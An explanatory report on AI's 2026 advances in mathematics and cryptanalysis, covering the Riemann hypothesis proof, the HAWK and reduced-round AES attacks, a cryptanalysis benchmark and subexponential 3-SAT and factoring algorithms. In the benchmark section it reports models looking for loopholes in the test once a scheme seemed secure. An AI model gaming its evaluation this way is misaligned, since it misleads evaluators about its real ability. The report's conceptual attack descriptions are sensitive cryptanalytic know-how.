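A month later, AI was working with far less human help. On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems and said a single agent had produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 a result.

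OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly one in eleven.

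### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a standard formula estimates how many there are up to any point. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and the formula is off by only 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis limits how large this error can get. The limit is about 1.1 million at a trillion and grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

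Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper explaining it. He had been drawn to the problem since he was a student. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises his account: he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. The proof was therefore a collaboration, unlike most of the October results.

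Nobody could have read 17 million lines, but within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified the proof. They relied on four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the Lean statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, the main public library of formal mathematics.
- Dozens of people ran the code through Lean and got the same result.
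- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, by different authors and in different programming languages, accepted every step. Two of these come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of these tests. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of the independent checkers got through the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Alpöge's code also proves a more general form of the hypothesis, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein later confirmed both results by computer. He also confirmed a second version, posted on 25 November. At 76,000 lines, it is less than half a percent of the original length, so people have a much better chance of understanding it.

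### Counting the solved problems

A few famous results might give a misleading picture, so *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many had been resolved. Mathematicians or AI resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months to early December 2026, during the wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no single year had more than four.

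Ranking by mentions favours problems with well-known names in busy fields, which are not always the most important. An "open" label can also be out of date. Some of the 111 problems that Thomas Bloom moved from open to solved on his website of Erdős's problems between January 2024 and August 2025 had been solved years earlier, Quanta Magazine (2026) reports. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) suggests using lists that mathematicians drew up long ago, such as David Hilbert's from 1900, but calls this a crude measure too. None of these objections seems big enough to explain a jump from at most four a year to 32 in six months.

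djbinder found no support for some people's suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which may take more searching than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release the share was 21%. Even an AI that could only find counterexamples might be useful to a codebreaker, because an attack on a cipher is also a single object with an unusual property, and it is often easy to check.

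### Solving and understanding

Mathematicians disagree about how much a solution is worth if nobody understands it. One of the October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for most of her career. According to her husband (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*), she found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "some alien craziness", but she also thought people had a lot to learn from it.

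DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, are much harsher and call the October release industrial pollution. Nearly fifty years ago, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticising it, generalising it and using it. Mathematicians have limited attention for this work, and OpenAI had just given them 722 manuscripts.

This argument is weaker than it was in 1979 as a claim about truth, because a Lean proof of the right statement settles whether a theorem is true even if nobody has read the proof. It is stronger as a claim about usefulness, although people learned from some of the AI results quickly and reused the unit distance technique within a week. The Jacobian formula also has a fairly simple idea behind it, which Tao explains. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has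 three linear factors, so you can split it back into a linear and a quadratic part in three ways, which is why the formula sends three different points to the same place. Tao still finds one step of the construction miraculous.

*The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston as saying that "the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. One of the results Bessis is proudest of takes only a few pages to prove once the right definitions are in place. Lists of open problems don't measure skill at inventing such definitions or at noticing that a question is worth asking. People had already posed nearly all the problems that AI solved in 2026. There are small exceptions, such as Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic described in August. The attempt failed, but Claude proved something else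 about the same subject as a by-product and offered to write it up.

In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) worries about how AI will affect mathematicians. They used to come to understand a subject through many frustrating hours of examples and failed proofs, but now they can paste a problem into an AI model and wait an hour or two. Others were mostly amazed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his own favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and calls the solutions deeply creative. Tim Santens expects mathematics to undergo "a massive transformation" as a research discipline.

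AI has clearly transformed how well-defined problems get solved. It is less clear whether it has started to build the kind of theory that reorganises a whole field, and a few months is a short time to judge. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he has no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians understood all the ideas in them. He adds that people could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI.

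### From a theorem to an attack

An attack that recovers keys works even if nobody can explain it, so a codebreaker has less need for understanding than a mathematician does. But most theorems don't provide an attack.

Cook gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a theorem whose proof would break no code. Attackers don't need the proof, because they could already run any factoring method that works if the hypothesis is true, then check the factors by multiplying them together. The hypothesis is also about how many primes there are, and knowing that doesn't reveal the two primes that make up a particular RSA key.

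The general form of the hypothesis has one well-known use in cryptography, testing whether a number is prime. If the hypothesis is true, any number the size of an RSA-2048 prime that passes a certain test with about a million different starting values must be prime. But software already ran the test with a few dozen random values, which leaves a negligible chance of error. In 2002 three Indian computer scientists also found a fast test that doesn't rely on any unproven hypothesis. A better test wouldn't have helped an attacker anyway, because the person making the key is the one who has to find primes.

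An attack on encryption is an algorithm, and AI has found new algorithms too. The October results include faster ways to multiply large numbers and to compute Fourier transforms, a basic tool of signal processing. Both beat a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. Aaronson gives the new running time as about n × (log n)^0.9999999999999, compared with n × log n before. For a billion data points, this saves less than a trillionth of the work, even if the new method has no extra overhead. Later that month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis by finding a faster algorithm for a logic problem called 3-SAT.

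Cook thinks coming up with an idea for an attack takes more creativity than settling conjectures. The new unit distance arrangements and the Jacobian formula are evidence that AI has some of that creativity. AI Frontiers adds that cryptanalysis suits AI for the same reason mathematics does, because results can be checked and an attack either recovers the key or doesn't. AI can also follow up every dull lead that a few hundred human specialists have no time for.

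There are two reasons to expect codebreaking to be harder than the mathematical results suggest. First, the October model could fail at ten problems out of eleven and still impress people, but an attacker who wants to read a particular message has to break the code that protects it. Second, when OpenAI set some agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that they don't, it could expect one of the two to be true. A fast attack on AES may not exist, and agents could not establish that by failing to find one, however many times they tried. Developers can partly get around this by starting with weakened codes, which are more likely to have an attack within reach, and strengthening them as the models improve.

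## How AI models find new attacks on ciphers and signatures

Machine learning had its first notable success against a modern cipher in 2019, on a weakened version. Aron Gohr trained a neural network to distinguish pairs of messages encrypted with Speck, a small cipher for cheap devices, from random data. He used the network to recover keys from a version with 11 of Speck's 22 rounds, in about 2³⁸ steps. From 2022, a series of attacks known as SALSA applied a similar idea to learning with errors, the lattice problem made of slightly wrong equations. As *TAPAS* (2025) describes, researchers train a model on millions of these equations. If the model then predicts the result of a new one better than chance, it must have learned something about the unknowns, which the researchers extract with carefully chosen queries. These attacks match or beat older methods in some settings. *Improving ML Attacks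 on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression* (Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attacks had succeeded on small and fairly sparse secrets, in which many of the unknowns are zero, and that more training data extends them only to somewhat denser ones. ML-KEM, the main post-quantum encryption standard, uses small secrets that are not sparse.

These networks learned from samples of data, without information about how the cipher worked. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) contrasts them with language models, which work on the algorithm itself. A language model can read a cipher's specification and decades of published attacks, propose a weakness, write a program to test it, and try something else if the test fails. According to Anthropic, such models could not break even the most basic ciphers in mid-2025. A year later, they were finding attacks that specialists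 had missed.

### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

According to Leiden University (2026), its professor Léo Ducas is part of the international team that designed the post-quantum signature scheme HAWK. HAWK's signatures take up only 555 bytes, and a device can make them using only whole-number arithmetic. In May 2026 NIST advanced HAWK to the third round of a competition for new signature standards.

A two-dimensional example illustrates the idea behind HAWK. Every point with whole-number coordinates can be reached by combining the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1), or by combining (2, 1) and (3, 2). Alice keeps the second pair secret but publishes their squared lengths, 5 and 13, and their dot product, 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8, which fixes the angle between them. To get back to the simple arrows, Eve needs whole numbers x and y that make 5x² + 16xy + 13y² equal to 1. She soon finds x = 2 and y = −1, since twice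 the first arrow minus the second is (1, 0). HAWK-256, the smallest version, has 512 dimensions, far too many for trial and error.

Eve's search would be smaller if she knew a symmetry of the grid, meaning a movement that puts every grid point exactly onto a grid point. Reflection in the horizontal axis is one. All the points that it leaves in place lie on a single line, and (1, 0) is among them, so Eve could search the line and ignore the rest of the plane. Cryptographers had already proved that finding a suitable symmetry would break HAWK, but they didn't know whether an attacker could get at one. An Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a way. HAWK uses a structured lattice to keep its keys short, and the symmetry comes from that structure. The attack, which Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, set out, goes roughly like this:

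1. From the public key, the attacker builds a second lattice in which the hidden symmetry appears as one of the shortest arrows.
2. The attacker looks for that arrow with a standard method, which repeatedly searches pieces of the lattice. For HAWK-256 each piece has 129 dimensions.
3. A fast procedure, which other researchers had already published, turns the symmetry into the secret key.

Nearly all the work is in the second step, and it grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

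| Version | Steps before | Steps after | Reduction in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4.4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 8 × 10³¹ times |

The Hacker News (2026) reports that recovering a key for HAWK-256, the small test version, is expected to take 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. The two sizes meant for real use are still out of reach. Attacking HAWK-512 takes about 2¹⁰⁸ steps, which would occupy a billion machines, each performing a billion steps a second, for about ten million years. But NIST's lowest security category requires about 2¹⁴³ steps, so HAWK-512 now falls short of that by a factor of 34 billion. Anthropic describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, but that is the trend as keys grow ever larger. At the two sizes meant for use, the exponent in the number of steps falls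 by 28% and 37%.

Longer keys would have restored HAWK's security but removed most of its advantage over its rivals. Its designers withdrew it from the competition on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published. Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising, relies on a different problem, and the attack does not work on it.

Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for the model. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together. One dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

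Human experts had also been attacking HAWK. In June 2026, Cong Ling and three colleagues proposed an attack that would have been far more damaging, because the computation it needed would have grown only as a fixed power of the key size. It relied on four unproved assumptions. Saarinen spent two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts programming the attack with the help of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that one of the assumptions was wrong. The attack repeats a step until it succeeds, and Ling's group expected the number of repetitions to grow slowly. When Saarinen doubled the size of a toy version, a quantity that governs this number rose from 242 to 87,330. After Anthropic's announcement, Ling wrote that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". He counted two defeats for his own group, because AI had helped to refute this attack and Claude had outdone the group's earlier method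 for reducing the number of dimensions.

### Seven of the ten rounds of AES

Anthropic's other main result concerns AES, which cryptographers have studied more than almost any other cipher. AES-128 arranges 16 bytes of a message in a four-by-four square and puts them through ten rounds. In each round it:

- replaces every byte with another, using a fixed table called the S-box
- shifts the rows of the square sideways
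- mixes the four bytes of each column together (except in the last round)
- combines the square with a part of the key.

Cryptanalysts measure the safety margin of AES by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Claude improved a seven-round attack from 2013 that uses a "meet-in-the-middle" method. The attacker takes 256 messages that differ in only one byte as they enter the four middle rounds, and lists the value of one byte from each as they come out. Four rounds of AES can produce only a tiny fraction of the 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible lists of 256 bytes, so the attacker can compute the relevant ones in advance and store them in a table. The attacker then collects real encrypted messages, guesses a few bytes of the key, and uses the guess to undo the outer rounds. If the resulting list is in the table, the guess is almost certainly right.

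Comparing fingerprints of the lists takes less computation than comparing the lists themselves. One byte of the key affects only the order of a list. In 2010 Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir pointed out that an attacker who ignores the order and just counts how often each value appears doesn't have to guess that byte. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini explain that Claude found a fingerprint that does the same for another byte. After some rearrangement, this byte multiplies every value in the list by one unknown number and adds another. With ordinary numbers, for example, multiplying by 3 and adding 5 turns 1, 2 and 4 into 8, 11 and 17. The gaps grow from 1 and 2 to 3 and 6, but the second is still twice the first. A fingerprint based on such ratios stays the same whatever the unknown numbers are, so the attacker no longer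 needs to try all 256 values of the byte. Claude called this trick a Möbius Bridge. It depends on the algebraic formula behind the S-box and wouldn't work if the S-box were a random table.

The new fingerprint takes longer to compute, and a straightforward version would cancel the whole gain. Claude found several shortcuts that cut the work from 2⁹⁹ steps to between 2⁸⁹ and 2⁹¹, a 200- to 800-fold reduction depending on how one counts.

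Nobody will ever carry out the attack, because it requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing with the same key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) puts the time needed to send this much data at about 20 trillion years, at a terabyte a second. Callas (2026), in *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, says this is "not going to happen in our space-time continuum". Claude did not reduce the data required, so Nasr and Carlini accept that the overall complexity has not improved. They also describe a version that balances data, time and memory, where the gain is 2.7 bits, or a factor of about 6.5. The same trick can't remove a second guess, because every other unknown byte goes through the column mixing, which destroys the simple multiply-and-add pattern.

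Claude did nearly all of this by itself, including the mathematics, but only after a researcher pushed it to be more ambitious. In early runs it gave up and reported that "there's nothing easy to find". The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try, and Claude rewrote its own working instructions to demand new ideas. The researcher then suggested seven rounds. Over the next three days Claude received only three substantive messages, which told it to look for new attacks, to stop trying to switch to a different cipher, and to ignore easy results.

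### Attacks on other weakened codes

Claude also attacked LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, and this time the attack was fast enough to run. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Claude's needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. Claude also found a practical attack on 6 of the 32 rounds of Serpent, the runner-up in the competition that AES won. Published work had needed more than 2⁷⁰ pairs. Both ciphers still have a wide security margin. In these three cases, Claude made known kinds of attack much more efficient, but it did not get through more rounds than people had already managed on paper.

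By November 2026 such work no longer required an unreleased model or a large budget. *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen practical results on weakened hash functions, found using both commercial and freely downloadable models. The models cost less than $1,000, not counting the computers that ran the heaviest attacks. One result solved a public challenge, open since 2011, to find two messages with the same fingerprint under six rounds of Keccak, the design behind the SHA-3 hash standard. SHA-3 uses 24 rounds. The estimated work fell from about 2⁸⁰ steps to 2⁴⁹, and anyone can check the two messages in a fraction of a second.

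Here too the model had given up. A researcher told it, "I know someone has already solved it", though as far as anyone knew, no one had. The model then re-examined its assumption that the data had to be symmetrical from the start, and found that symmetry in the middle rounds was enough. Liu and colleagues have since built this encouragement into their system, without the false claim, by including an agent whose only job is to challenge the others when they declare a problem impossible.

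### What the models can and can't break

A few selected successes don't show how often models succeed. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 191 real ciphers, hash functions, and public-key encryption and signature schemes, most of them from NIST's competitions. The model gets the source code and can query a separate program that holds the secrets and responds only to queries the rules allow. To succeed, the model must submit an attack that works again with fresh keys.

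People had already published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. Nearly all of the other 142 had no published practical attack, so Fluri and colleagues also made three weakened versions of most of these. The table gives the percentage that each model broke in at least one of two attempts.

| Schemes | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
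| Practical attack known | 85.7 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 65.3 |
| Weakened: easy | 35.7 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 22.1 | 14.3 |
| Weakened: medium | 23.6 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 13.6 | 9.3 |
| Weakened: hard | 16.9 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| Full strength | 8.9 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

The high scores in the first row may partly reflect memory, since the models had probably read about many of these attacks. The last row is also less alarming than it looks, because only two of the 14 schemes that the models together broke at full strength had flaws in the design itself. The models broke ten of the others through programming mistakes and two through gaps in the specification.

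One of the two was SpoC, a cipher for small devices. It skips a scrambling step when the message is empty, so an attacker who requests one empty message and one short one can work backward to the key. Two of the models found this attack independently. The other was KINDI, a lattice-based encryption scheme whose designers had left out a standard safety check because they had a proof that it was unnecessary. The proof wrongly assumes that only one ciphertext can lead to a given result, and Mythos 5 used this mistake to recover the secret key.

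When the models failed, they had usually identified the right weakness but run out of time to turn it into a working program. None of them broke SIKE, although the 2022 attack that broke it is public. When a full-strength scheme looked secure, most models spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test. The scores are a lower limit on what AI can do now, because developers have released stronger models since July and because Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked the work.

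### Cheap ideas, expensive checks

Most cryptographic papers receive far less scrutiny than a NIST candidate. In August 2026 Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher with no doctorate in cryptography or mathematics, began using AI to look for mistakes in them, later together with Bartosz Naskręcki, who knows more algebra. Olejnik, in *AI grinding*, describes how they let AI generate large numbers of possible attacks and trust none of them until a test confirms it. Several published constructions failed, including these:

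- A scheme for computing on encrypted data hides its secret key behind random noise. For a whole family of permitted settings, one of the scheme's own steps removes the noise, and anyone can usually calculate the secret key from the public one. Olejnik found this on the day he started looking, in the same month that a journal published the paper.
- An electronic voting scheme lets voters make fake receipts, so that nobody can force them to prove how they voted. The fakes have a statistical pattern that gives them away.
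- A commitment scheme is supposed to work like a sealed envelope, whose contents the sender can't change later. The checking rule multiplies both sides of an equation by a number that the sender supplies. If the sender supplies zero, the equation becomes 0 = 0, and the envelope can contain anything.

None of these attacks takes deep mathematics to understand. They went unnoticed because few people had the time or motive to look, and AI makes looking easy. Olejnik's main difficulty was filtering out bad ideas.

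Bad ideas are quick to rule out when a computer can test them. The attack on HAWK-256 can be tested this way, but the full AES attack takes at least 2⁸⁹ steps, which is too many to run. Claude took about a week to devise the AES attack, and two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, then spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was right. They proved the central property of the fingerprint in Lean and ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key. On the full-size seven-round cipher, they recovered all 50 test keys, but only by giving the program the matching table entry and the rare pair of messages that a real attacker would have to find. These tests make a serious mistake unlikely, but they leave some doubt about the exact speed-up, as Green points out on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He has found that models are better at producing results that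 only look real than at producing real ones.

AI can do some of the checking. Saarinen has models from different companies check each other's work, and expects conferences to start requiring machine-checkable proofs. *ShannonProver* (2026) reports that AI agents can write a substantial part of such proofs for cryptography, though they still struggle to break a large proof into manageable pieces. Liu and colleagues have their agents start with an attack they can run on a weakened version of the target, and only then extend the theory to stronger versions. Their checking agents don't see the discussion that produced a claim, so they can't absorb the same mistakes.

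The bottleneck offers less protection than it may seem to, because it delays attacks that nobody can run, which are harmless for now. A criminal with a working attack on a widely used code could carry it out without a Lean proof or a referee's approval.

### Old tools and new ideas

Green argues that the July results came from applying known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. He writes that the HAWK attack "does not invent fundamentally new mathematics", and Saarinen agrees that HAWK's designers knew most of the ingredients. The AES attack is the latest in a line of improvements that goes back to 2008. A day after Anthropic's announcement, four academic cryptographers submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* (Bao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) to an archive. Their paper speeds up the same seven-round attack by exploiting the same part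 of the S-box. They can hardly have done all that work in a day, so they had probably reached a similar idea on their own.

To prove Green wrong, AI would have to come up with a whole new method of attack, as differential cryptanalysis once was. That method tracks how a small difference between two messages spreads through a cipher, and every designer has had to guard against it since it was published around 1990. The researchers asked Claude for a new paradigm on the level of differential cryptanalysis, according to the record of its reasoning that Anthropic (2026) published. Claude produced the Möbius Bridge, which is clever but much narrower.

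The work of Liu and colleagues comes a little closer. One of their attacks targets seven rounds of AES as part of a hash function, where the attacker can choose the key, so it does not help anyone read encrypted messages. Earlier attacks of this type treated every S-box that the difference passes through as an obstacle. The agents found that once an attacker fixes the differences going in and out, those S-boxes follow simple linear rules. This cut the work from 2⁵⁶ steps to 2³², and a laptop found an example in seconds. Liu and colleagues consider the technique new, but they too place it within existing methods and don't compare it with the invention of differential cryptanalysis.

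Green's view is another reason to expect public-key schemes to fail before AES. Decades of work with known tools have not broken AES, so breaking it would probably take a new tool. A public-key scheme may fall to old tools that nobody has thought of combining, as SIKE did, and Green considers this the most worrying thing about the HAWK attack. He was writing in July. In November, AI found a quantum algorithm for structured lattices, which is a harder test of his judgement.

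## New algorithms for the problems behind public-key encryption

HAWK was not in use when AI weakened it, but in the autumn of 2026 AI produced new algorithms for the mathematical problems behind cryptography in everyday use, including problems on elliptic curves and on the structured lattices of the main post-quantum standards. These results are all asymptotic, and nobody has publicly shown that any of the algorithms beats the older attacks at the key sizes people use. Most of the new algorithms grew out of a faster way to solve a kind of logic puzzle.

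### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT puzzle has a number of on/off switches and a list of rules, each of which mentions at most three switches. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Take three switches, A, B and C, and these three rules:

- A is on, or B is on, or C is on
- A is off, or B is off
- B is on, or C is off

Three of the eight settings obey all the rules: only A on, only B on, or only B and C on. Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ steps. The best methods before October 2026 took about 1.3ⁿ steps, which is much better but still exponential.

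In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time on some puzzles. More precisely, for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT puzzle with n switches within 2^(εn) steps.

OpenAI published a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published a separate one less than six hours later. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the same running time for both:

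2^O(n × log log n / √log n)

The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. Whatever that factor is, √log n eventually outgrows it, so for any positive ε, however small, the running time is below 2^(εn) once n is large enough. Theorists write this as 2^o(n).

### Counting without trying everything

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods in terms of teams. Suppose a puzzle has 100 switches in two teams of 50, and no rule involves switches from both teams. You can count the valid settings for each team separately and multiply the results. This takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰, about 560 trillion times fewer. Hard puzzles don't split up like this, so the algorithm gradually changes the puzzle into one that does, and works backward from there.

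In their example, the rules are "A or B is on" and "B or C is on". Five of the eight settings are good. The algorithm would find this number as follows:

1. Write 1 for on and 0 for off. For each setting, give each rule a score of 1 if the setting obeys it and 0 if not, and multiply the two scores. Adding up the results for all eight settings gives the number of good ones.
2. In the second rule, replace B with the mixture (1 − T) × B + T × C, where T is a number that the algorithm can change like a dial. The total from the first step then becomes 5 − 2T.
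3. At T = 1 the mixture is just C, so the second rule becomes "C or C is on" and the puzzle splits. A and B have three good settings and C has one, which gives a total of 3 × 1 = 3.
4. Work out how fast the total changes at T = 1. It falls by 2 for each unit of T, so at T = 0 it must be 3 + 2 = 5.

Here the total follows a straight line, but in a large puzzle it follows a complicated curve, so the algorithm needs several values of T and more information about how the curve bends at each. The algorithm also can't separate the teams completely, so rules may use a few summaries of the other teams, such as how many of their switches are on. It then goes through every combination of these summaries. Smaller teams need more summaries, so OpenAI had to balance team size against the number of summaries to keep the total computation below exponential.

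*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's method works. The algorithm turns the puzzle into a set of tables in which every two share some unknown bits and must agree on them. It rewrites the test for agreement as a sum of simpler terms, some added and some subtracted, then merges groups of tables and repeats the process. Each round multiplies the exponent by about 0.71 but squares the number of tables required. Starting from two tables, ten rounds divide the exponent by 32 and require 2¹⁰²⁴ tables. The saving therefore grows extremely slowly with the number of tables.

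### How large a puzzle has to be

The next table shows how slowly by giving the new exponent as a percentage of n, using natural logarithms, for two possible values of the missing constant. Anything above 100% is worse than trying every setting.

| Number of switches | Constant 1 | Constant 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74% | 221% |
| 1 million | 71% | 212% |
| 1 billion | 67% | 200% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 36% | 108% |

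Dias and Lima calculate that with a constant of 3, the formula beats trying every setting only when the puzzle has more than about 10¹²⁶ switches (the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms). With a constant of 10, the puzzle needs more than 10³⁵¹⁷ switches. They also calculate that when there are only a few rules per switch, OpenAI's proof guarantees no gain until the number of switches and rules is so large that writing it down takes more than a billion binary digits.

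Such figures can improve quickly. By 30 October, Majdoddin had used Claude to refine Anthropic's algorithm for puzzles with as many rules as switches. The size at which it starts to beat the best older methods fell from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still far too large to be useful. For 3-SAT in general, he proves that, in a simplified model of the computation required, no algorithm with the same basic design can gain anything on puzzles with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches. A practical version would need a different kind of step, and he does not think that would be enough by itself.

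Other researchers have looked for simpler proofs. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites *An elementary refutation of ETH*, which Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted in November. A simpler proof doesn't necessarily lead to a faster algorithm, but it lets more people look for one.

Brunner and colleagues think the refutation changes surprisingly little for theorists. They suggest returning to a 1990 hypothesis by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt, which rules out solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithms are consistent with it, and many results that assumed ETH still hold with slightly weaker bounds. If the hypothesis is true, no general 3-SAT solver can give a codebreaker a large shortcut on every puzzle. But it doesn't limit how quickly particular problems with special structure can be solved, and factoring is much easier than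 the hypothesis allows 3-SAT to be.

### Turning a code into a logic puzzle

A computer encrypts a message by passing bits through simple electronic gates. An AND gate, for example, has two inputs, x and y, and its output z is on only when both inputs are on. Three rules describe it completely:

- x is on, or z is off
- y is on, or z is off
- x is off, or y is off, or z is on

Eve can use such rules to factor 187, the public number from the small RSA example. She takes a circuit that multiplies a four-bit number by a five-bit number, gives every wire a switch, and writes down the rules for every gate. She adds rules that fix the output to 10111011, which is 187 in binary. The last bit of the output comes from an AND gate whose inputs are the last bits of the two factors. Since that bit is on, the first two rules force both inputs on, so both factors are odd. Only one setting of the switches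 satisfies all the rules, and its input switches read 1011 and 10001, which are 11 and 17 in binary.

The same method works for AES keys and elliptic curves, because a computer can quickly check a guess at either. A solver that can only count solutions is also enough, because Eve can find the answer one bit at a time. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)*, uses this idea. Suppose Eve wants the four-bit factor of 187 and can count how many factors start with given bits:

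- One starts with 1.
- One starts with 10.
- One starts with 101.
- None starts with 1010, so the factor must be 1011.

However, the solver's running time depends on the number of switches, which is usually far larger than the key. A circuit that multiplies two 1,024-bit numbers using the method taught in school needs about six million gates. Even if the missing constant were 1, the new algorithms would take about 2^4,200,000 steps to factor RSA-2048, while trying every odd 1,024-bit number would take fewer than 2^1023.

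The new algorithms can help an attack only if the puzzle is hardly any larger than the secret. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes this difficulty for some network problems. The natural way to rewrite a network with n points as a puzzle needs about n × log n switches, and the extra factor of log n outweighs the √log n that the new algorithms save. Researchers who wanted to apply the 3-SAT result to codes therefore had to find very compact ways to write the codes.

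### Faster factoring in theory

Rousseau did this for factoring less than 24 hours after the ETH refutations appeared. His algorithm finds the smallest prime factor of any number N in N^o(1) steps, and a 35,000-line Lean proof confirms it. The previous record for a deterministic method, one that makes no random choices, was about N^(1/5) steps, or roughly 2⁴¹⁰ for RSA-2048.

On 25 November, Google's Cogentic, a team of AI agents, proved without relying on unproved assumptions that a deterministic algorithm can factor numbers in the same broad speed class as the number field sieve, which attackers have used since the 1990s. The previous best proven result dated from 1992, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google's Cogentic AI Posts Six Math Proofs in a Day*. The proof gives attackers nothing new, because the sieve already works in that speed class and they don't need a deterministic method or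 a proof that their method always works. The sieve takes about 2¹¹⁷ steps for RSA-2048, according to a standard formula that rests on unproved assumptions.

The number field sieve is also "subexponential", but in a much stronger sense than the new 3-SAT algorithms. Doubling the length of an RSA key from 2,048 to 4,096 bits raises the sieve's exponent only from 117 to about 157, whereas doubling the number of switches nearly doubles the exponent for the 3-SAT algorithms. A subexponential attack could therefore be strong enough to force everyone to use longer keys, or too weak to make a noticeable difference.

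### Elliptic curves

Elliptic-curve keys can be much shorter than RSA keys because no subexponential attack on the usual kinds of curve was known. An elliptic-curve public key is a point Q = kP (k copies of a known point P added together), and k is the private key. The standard attack, Pollard's rho method, works like this:

1. Eve repeatedly combines P and Q in different amounts, such as 5P + 8Q, and keeps track of the points she gets.
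2. Eventually two different combinations give the same point. In a group with N points, this happens after about √N attempts, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday.
3. If 5P + 8Q equals 17P + 2Q, then 6Q equals 12P, so k is 2.

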